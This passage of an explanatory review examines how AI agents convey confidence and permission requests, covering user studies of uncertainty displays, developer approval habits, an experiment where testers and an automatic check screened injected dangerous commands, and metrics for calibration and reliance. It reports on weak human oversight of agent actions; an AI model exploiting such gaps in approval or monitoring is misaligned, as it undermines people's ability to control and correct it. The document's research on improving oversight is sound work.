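Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults a single chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some people also saw a mark of high or low confidence, given as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase. The researchers assigned the marks regardless of whether the answer was right. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. That is a small difference for such different levels of confidence, and people still found low-confidence answers fairly accurate.

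Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Among people who had seen a confidence mark, trust rose by about half a point if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong. On average, trust fell slightly more after a high-confidence mark (0.57 points) than after a low-confidence one (0.41). Nobody had to act on the answers, so the experiment can't show whether seeing "30%" would have stopped anyone from taking the wrong dose.

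The wording of a hedge may also matter. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, Kim and colleagues showed in 2024 that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's wrong answers, while an impersonal "there is uncertainty" was less effective. Hedges do not necessarily make people more accurate overall, because they can also make people doubt right answers.

A more detailed display can show which parts of an answer are uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with a model's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. A second saw an uncertainty bar for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a number for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw red shading over uncertain words. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

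| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Own answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| The whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, but no display made them significantly more accurate. When people saw the diagram of reasoning steps, they opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without leaving the page. The level of detail may not be the only cause of these differences, because the displays also differed in design and in the source of their figures.

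A drop in checking would matter more before a deletion. A user who reads a neat diagram of an assistant's uncertainty may feel that someone has inspected the folder, even though all the figures came from the model proposing to delete it.

A display can instead direct the user to a check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) linked each doubtful point in a long answer to information for judging it and to possible responses. In a small study with 18 participants, this made checking more efficient and less demanding than confidence cues alone did. The study involved text rather than commands, but the same approach would suit a request to delete a folder, which can include a button that lists the files with no other copy.

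### What developers do with a request

Two surveys from autumn 2026 asked software developers how they handle these requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| What people said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 77% |
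| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 64% |
| Read requests carefully | 48% |
| Skim requests | 34% |
| Have become less careful over time | 34% |
| Check which file the request names | 32% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25% |
| Approve by default | 21% |

People also judged whether an action fitted the task and what it could damage. Sixty-nine per cent were less likely to allow a deletion than other actions, and 23% said they would never allow one. One interviewee asks the agent to explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete the item personally. That person also keeps backups to undo mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests show whether the action is reversible and how to recover from it.

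Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This was not significantly different from the 67% of other developers who did so. Reviewing an agent's code and reviewing its actions therefore seem to be separate habits.

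Developers who knew about the risks did not review agents' actions more closely. Most developers were very concerned about unsafe commands and leaked secrets. Yet 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use could otherwise have explained it, since heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more requests. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less careful approval than other developers for six of seven types of action.

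Approving a familiar, harmless command without study can be reasonable, so these answers don't measure mistakes. But they suggest that a general warning about the dangers of agents would add little, because these developers already know the dangers. Developers who inspected "diffs", which show code changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

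Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of requests according to the earlier engineering article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, the company published both figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

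Better evidence comes from an experiment in the later article. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automatic check stopped 89% of the same ones. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, much as people answer fewer alarms when most are false. The published totals also show how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

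| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, and 15% of those it blocked. Their approval would therefore have been a weak backup to the check, especially for the commands it missed. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The catch rates also don't show how many harmless commands the testers and the check would each have stopped.

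Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day with 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip. Salerno and colleagues report that rules users wrote in advance stopped less overreach than either asking about each action or leaving the decision to an automatic reviewer. Participants who could write standing rules set most of them to "ask", so the decisions came back to them as requests, and they approved most of the actions that went too far.

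### The untested message

We know of no experiment in which an agent's permission request stated a probability of harm. Wu and colleagues list a simpler idea, a preview of what an action will change, but only as a hypothesis for future research. Designers therefore have to decide which results from studies of robots, roads and alarms are likely to hold for developers approving an agent's actions.

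The action threshold is calculated the same way for language-model agents that ask people to approve risky actions. The agent still needs to say which event its probability refers to, and the probability still needs to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. Describing exactly what an action will change is also promising, given the block-building experiment and the developers who read diffs.

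The large benefits of stating a number in the scouting experiments may not carry over to language-model agents. In those experiments, the partner made between eight and fifteen decisions per mission and soon learned what was behind each door. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day while doing other work, and may not discover for months that a deleted file mattered. The probabilities are also much smaller. Players of the road-salting game often ignored a 20% chance of frost, so a developer could easily dismiss a 1% chance of losing a week's work.

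An assistant could use the probability to decide whether to ask for approval at all. If it asked every time and included the probability, most of the figures would be tiny, and users would probably stop reading them. Suppose one action in 500 is dangerous, and the estimate passes the threshold for 89% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. The assistant would then interrupt its user about six times in 500 actions instead of 500, and about 15% of those requests would concern a real danger. However, 11% of dangerous actions would go ahead without a request, so actions that could cause very large losses need a lower threshold.

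### "Delete the old backup folder"

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to tidy up a project, and the assistant finds a folder named "backup_old". Nobody has opened it for 14 months, and a newer backup contains all but 212 of its files, but a billing program still references the folder. The assistant estimates a 4% chance that the user will need at least one of those 212 files. If the folder had been deleted, it estimates that replacing what was lost would then take 24 hours of work. Moving the folder to an external drive would take five minutes and keep everything.

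The expected loss from permanently deleting the folder is 4% of 1,440 minutes, or about 58 minutes. The external drive is better whenever the probability is above 5/1,440, or about 0.35%.

The decision is much closer if the storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days. If the user would notice nine in ten losses within that time and could restore the files in two minutes, the average time lost by deleting a needed file would fall from 1,440 minutes to 146.

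| | Average loss at 4% | Average loss at 1% | External drive is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete permanently | 58 min | 14 min | 0.35% |
| Delete, with 30 days to restore | 5.8 min | 1.5 min | 3.4% |
| Move to the external drive | 5 min | 5 min | |

Reversibility raises the threshold about tenfold but doesn't change the probability that the user will need a file. A request that gives only the 4% probability leaves out whether the action can be undone, which the user also needs to know to decide.

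The agent should report its evidence, as the scouting robot should mention the voices it heard, so that the user can correct the estimate. If the billing program is four times as likely to mention the folder when someone still needs it as when no one does, the estimate without that clue would be 1%. A user who knows that the company retired the program last year can use that estimate instead. At 1%, they should still use the external drive if deletion is permanent, but they can delete the folder if they have 30 days to restore it.

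| Part of the request | Wording | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | "212 files in this folder have no other copy" | Names what the user could lose |
| Probability | "about a 4% chance that you will need one of them" | Makes clear what the percentage refers to |
| Consequence | "replacing them could take about 24 hours of work" | Lets the user work out a threshold |
| Reversibility | "I can't undo this" | Separates this from a deletion the user can reverse |
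| Evidence | "the billing program still mentions the folder; without that, I would say 1%" | Lets the user correct the estimate |
| Safer alternative | "I can move it to the external drive in five minutes" | Gives the user a better choice than yes or no |

The assistant should base the 4% on a record if there is one, such as a log showing that users later needed two of 50 similar folders. Without a record, it can give a range, such as 1% to 10%, and even a 1% risk is too high for permanent deletion.

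A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents skim requests and a quarter look mainly at the command or title, so the most important facts should come first. The assistant should also say what a refusal covers, because "no" could mean "keep this folder" or "stop deleting backups". The request might read: "Permanently delete backup_old? I can't undo this, and 212 files have no other copy. There is about a 4% chance that you will need one of these files, and replacing them could take 24 hours of work. I recommend moving the folder to the external drive, which takes five minutes." Below it, the user could choose "Move it", "Show me the 212 files", "Delete it permanently", "Keep this folder" or "Keep all backups". The evidence about the billing program would appear next to the list of files.

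## Testing whether the message worked

Suppose a robot starts reporting "a 33% chance that you will be injured" instead of "I think the place is safe", and its partners go on getting hurt. The robot's estimates may be wrong, people may misread the number, or they may compare it with one half instead of 22%. Each fault needs a different repair, so it makes sense to test for them in order:

| Question | What to record | Measure |
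|---|---|---|
| Is the agent calibrated? | Stated probabilities and what was inside | Calibration error, AUC and Brier score |
| What probability does the person take from the message? | The person's own estimate after the message | Gap between that estimate and the stated figure |
| Does the person act on the right side of the threshold? | Each action and the probability at the time | Average avoidable loss |
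| Does the pair lose less than either alone? | Losses of the person, the agent and the pair | Gain over the better of the two |

### Scoring the agent's probabilities

The quickest check is to compare the average stated probability with the share of buildings that turn out to be dangerous. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) calls this calibration in the large. Overestimates for some buildings can cancel underestimates for others, so testers also group similar forecasts and measure the gap between the average stated probability and the share of dangerous buildings in each group. The average of these gaps, with larger groups given more weight, is the expected calibration error.

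A robot that says 20% at every door passes both checks if 20% of buildings are dangerous. The Brier score also rewards telling buildings apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a hazard and 0 for none:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

| Building | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 78% | Dangerous | 0.048 |
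| Doctor's office | 33% | Safe | 0.109 |
| Warehouse | 10% | Safe | 0.010 |
| School | 5% | Safe | 0.003 |
| Bakery | 3% | Safe | 0.001 |

The average score is 0.034, and lower is better. Saying 20% at all five doors would score 0.16. An agent gets the lowest expected score by stating the true probability, and any error in the stated probability adds its square to the expected score. A robot that says 30% when the true probability is 15% therefore worsens its expected score by 0.15², or 0.0225.

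The measures can give conflicting results. The table below applies them to three robots: the example robot at a base rate of 20%, the same robot with a degraded camera that detects half the hazards while the detection rate in its model is still set to 90%, and a robot that always reports 20%. AUC is the chance that a dangerous building gets a higher figure than a safe one, with ties counting as half.

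| | Working camera | Degraded camera | Always 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast minus share of hazards | 0 | −5 points | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 10 points | 0 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.075 | 0.143 | 0.160 |

Of the three robots, only the degraded one is poorly calibrated, yet it has a better Brier score than the robot that always says 20%. Hoessly warns against reading a low score as proof of calibration or comparing scores between different groups of cases. In one of Hoessly's simulations, perfect predictions typically scored 0.168. In another, with a different spread of risks, predictions that were ten points too high scored 0.064.

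When a hazard is rare, a robot can get a good Brier score (lower is better) without ever warning anyone. If 1% of buildings are dangerous, a robot that always says 0% scores 0.0100, almost the same as the 0.0099 scored by one that always says 1%.

The Brier score also penalizes errors that don't affect any decision. A robot that says 90% when the truth is 60% adds 0.09 to its expected score, but its partner should wear gear either way. Saying 20% when the truth is 40% adds only 0.04, but a partner who believes it loses 32 seconds on average. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends bounded versions of the score, which count only the thresholds that matter for the decision.

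### Asking people what they understood

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 122 people read language models' answers with the models' usual explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence, which people could not see, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The AUC for people's estimates was only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information in the models' confidence did not reach people. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

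When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and had a higher AUC. Their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, so a message can pass the second test and still fail the third.

Testers can ask partners at a door, "How likely is it that you will be injured if you go in without gear?" Testers need more than the average answer. If the robot says 33% and five partners answer 10%, 15%, 30%, 35% and 75%, the average is 33%, but two of the five believe that the risk is below the threshold. The disagreement shows up in the average gap between each answer and the robot's figure, which is about 18 points. Since the question may make people think harder, testers should ask it at only some of the doors.

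### Scoring the action, then the pair

A partner who wears gear when the probability of a hazard is 33% has chosen well, even if the building turns out to be empty. The fair score for an action is therefore its avoidable loss, which is its average loss at the probability the partner faced minus the average loss of the best action at that probability. Going in unprotected at 33% has an avoidable loss of 19 seconds, and wearing gear at 20% has an avoidable loss of 4 seconds.

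The action alone doesn't show why someone made a mistake. One partner may go in unprotected because they took 33% to mean 10%, and another because they understood the number but would use protection only at 50% or higher. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, separate belief loss, which comes from failing to tell different displays apart, from optimization loss, which comes from using the information badly. They point out that a yes-or-no action often isn't enough to separate the two, so an experimenter should also ask people what they believe.

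The fourth test is whether the pair does better than the better of its two members alone. In the scouting example, a partner who knows only the base rate loses 36 seconds per building, and one who simply obeys the robot loses 14. A pair that loses 20 seconds does better than the person alone but worse than if the person had obeyed the robot. This result is common. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

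### Why agreement rates mislead

Many studies report how often people follow the machine and treat a rate close to the machine's accuracy as a good sign. Suppose a robot is right 80% of the time and its partner follows it on a random 80% of occasions. The partner is correct when following a right verdict or rejecting a wrong one:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

That is 12 points worse than following every verdict. A partner with the same 80% agreement could be correct every time, by rejecting only the wrong verdicts, or only 60% of the time, by rejecting only right ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point with a different example. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

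A rise in accuracy can mislead too. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right about 75% of the listings. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
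| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Correct if people had followed the same share at random | 57.5% | 62.1% |

The last row is calculated from the published figures. In both groups, people did only about four or five points better than if they had followed the machine at random, so nearly all of the improvement came from agreeing more often. They would have done even better by agreeing every time. If the same display accompanied a machine that was usually wrong, extra agreement would make decisions worse.

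### What the 2018 scouting figures imply

The same method gives a closer look at the 2018 scouting experiment. Wang and colleagues reported how often students agreed with the robot and how often they were correct, but not how often they followed right and wrong verdicts separately. Those two rates can be worked out, because exactly 12 of the 15 verdicts in each town were right. Let *a* be the share of right verdicts that students followed and *w* the share of wrong ones. If "correct" means that the choice of gear matched the building's true state, then:

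0.8*a* + 0.2*w* = agreement

0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = correct decisions

| | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Right verdicts followed (*a*) | 86% | 90% |
| Wrong verdicts followed (*w*) | Nearly all | 35% |
| Correct if students had followed the same share at random | 74% | 67% |

When students saw the confidence figure, they accepted about one wrong verdict per town instead of three and followed slightly more of the right ones. A useful message should have both effects. In the used-car result, people instead became more accepting of both good and bad advice.

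Solving the equations for the first column gives *w* = 100.75%, which is impossible, but rounding could explain it. If students had followed every wrong verdict, they would have been correct 69.3% of the time, which the paper could have rounded to 69%.

The definition of "correct" is a bigger uncertainty, because Wang and colleagues explain it only with the example "ending in safety", and wearing needless gear also ends in safety. If they counted needless gear as correct, the 31% of decisions that were incorrect must all have been unprotected entries into dangerous buildings. The robot's wrong verdicts could account for at most 20 of those 31 percentage points. The rest would have to come from students ignoring warnings, and that would account for every disagreement they had with the robot, so no student could ever have put on gear after hearing "safe". That is hard to believe, and the 2016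 experiment evidently counted needless gear as a mistake, so "correct" more likely meant that the choice matched the building's true state.

Oddly, students without the figure rejected 14% of the robot's right verdicts and almost none of its wrong ones. Perhaps an injury led them to wear gear at the next door, where the robot was usually right. Checking this would require the log of individual decisions.

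### Following too much, or in the wrong cases

Someone who accepts many of an AI's wrong answers may be relying on it too often, or may be relying on it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these faults. It defines reliance as the share of cases in which the person goes with the AI, counting only those where the person's first judgment differed from the AI's. Von Felten and colleagues note that nobody can infer reliance when the two already agree.

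Suppose the robot and its partners disagree 100 times. In 50 of these cases, the robot has a strong reading and is right 90% of the time. In the other 50, its reading is faint and it is right 30% of the time, so the partner is right 70% of the time. Partners follow the robot in 35 of the strong cases and 25 of the faint ones.

| Policy | Expected right decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the robot, the better of the two (baseline) | 60 |
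| Follow the better judge in each case (benchmark) | 80 |
| Follow the robot 60 times, in the best-chosen cases | 76 |
| What the partners did | 58 |

The partners make 22 fewer right decisions than the benchmark. They lose four of these by following the robot 60 times instead of the ideal 50, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 18 are discrimination loss, which comes from following the robot in the wrong cases. Telling these partners to trust the robot less would recover few of the lost decisions. They need a message that separates strong readings from faint ones. For a hidden hazard, the same calculation should use seconds lost instead of right decisions.

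Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions and seemed to rely too much on the AI. Over-reliance reduced their performance very little, and most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even ideal cooperation could barely improve on it, so the researchers had little chance of finding a team that beat it. In the third, people did better when they gave a probability that a defendant would be rearrested than when they predicted yes or no.

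The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because a calculation that fits past cases too closely exaggerates what an ideal partner could have achieved. It also requires an initial judgment, and a scouting partner may have only the base rate.

Later work avoids the second problem by looking for information that people left unused. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain by adding a signal to what someone's decisions already reveal. The example robot's report has 22 seconds of unused value per building if its partner ignores it, and none if the partner wears gear after every warning and at no other time, because the partner's actions then reveal the whole report. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that a better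 score on a standard test shows that an AI's signal is worth more by itself, but a team needs to know how much the signal is worth when combined with the person's own information.

### Why ratings cannot replace these tests

Trust ratings and self-reported understanding are easy to collect, and sometimes the message that people rate highest is also the most effective. In one experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 80 people answered logic questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who also saw a language model's explanations gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. They were also the most accurate, at 72.5%, compared with 47% for people who saw probabilities.

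In another experiment from the same work, 100 people solved visual puzzles, most of them with AI support. This time the display of probabilities had the highest average ratings on all three scales, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of support. Nobody could have told from the ratings alone which of the two situations they were in. The 2018 students also felt they understood the robot better when it stated its confidence, but their scores for naming its faulty part fell.

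*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and distinguishes trust, a general impression, from the ability to accept good advice and reject bad advice case by case. Trust is worth recording because it may help predict who will stop using the robot, but a trust rating doesn't show whether someone put the gear on at the right doors.

### A fair comparison of two formats

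To compare two formats, such as "8%" and "1 in 12", researchers should randomly assign each person to one format and give both groups the same sequence of cases. Both messages should carry the same information, unlike those in Du and colleagues' experiment.

The base rate should be realistic, because people respond to alarms partly according to how often they have been real. But lowering it can make the message useless. With a base rate of 1%, a warning from the example sensor means only an 8% chance of danger. That is below the 22% threshold, so the best partner would ignore every warning, and neither format could help. The message becomes useful again if the precaution takes one minute and an unprotected encounter wastes 20. The threshold is then 5%, and heeding warnings cuts the average loss from 12 seconds per case to about 8.

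Those costs should also noticeably affect participants' pay. Wu and colleagues analyze a hypothetical road-salting study in which salting unnecessarily costs 10 points and leaving an icy lot unsalted costs 100. Someone who used the forecast perfectly would earn $0.943 per decision, and someone who never looked at it would earn $0.920. This 2.5% difference gives people little reason to read the display, so researchers could learn little about the format from a null result. They can calculate the difference before recruiting anyone.

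Rare hazards require many trials:

| What the study has to observe at a 1% base rate | Trials for each format |
|---|---|
| 50 hazards on average | 5,000 |
| At least 50 hazards, with 95% probability | About 6,200 |
| 50 hazards that the robot itself misses, on average, if its hit rate is 90% | 50,000 |

Du and colleagues had each student complete 100 ten-second trials. At that rate, 5,000 trials per format would take 50 people for each format, or 100 in all. With only 50 hazards per format, if people take the precaution in about 80% of them, the margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points for each format, and a difference between formats of less than about 16 points could easily be chance. Repeated decisions by the same person are also less informative than decisions by different people, which widens these margins.

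A simulation avoids part of this problem. The experimenters set the true probability in every case, so they can score each decision by its average loss, as LeClerc did with road salting, whether or not a hazard follows. Every trial then contributes to the comparison. They still need actual hazards to learn how people react to injuries and false alarms, and to check a real agent's calibration.

Trials should last long enough for habits to form, since people may read the first ten warnings carefully and the next hundred hardly at all. Participants' experience also matters, because novices may benefit from a format that a firefighter or a programmer would stop reading within a week. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices. A study of permission requests should therefore recruit people who already use coding agents, let them work on protected copies of projects they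 care about, and compare their avoidable losses in the first week with those in the fourth.
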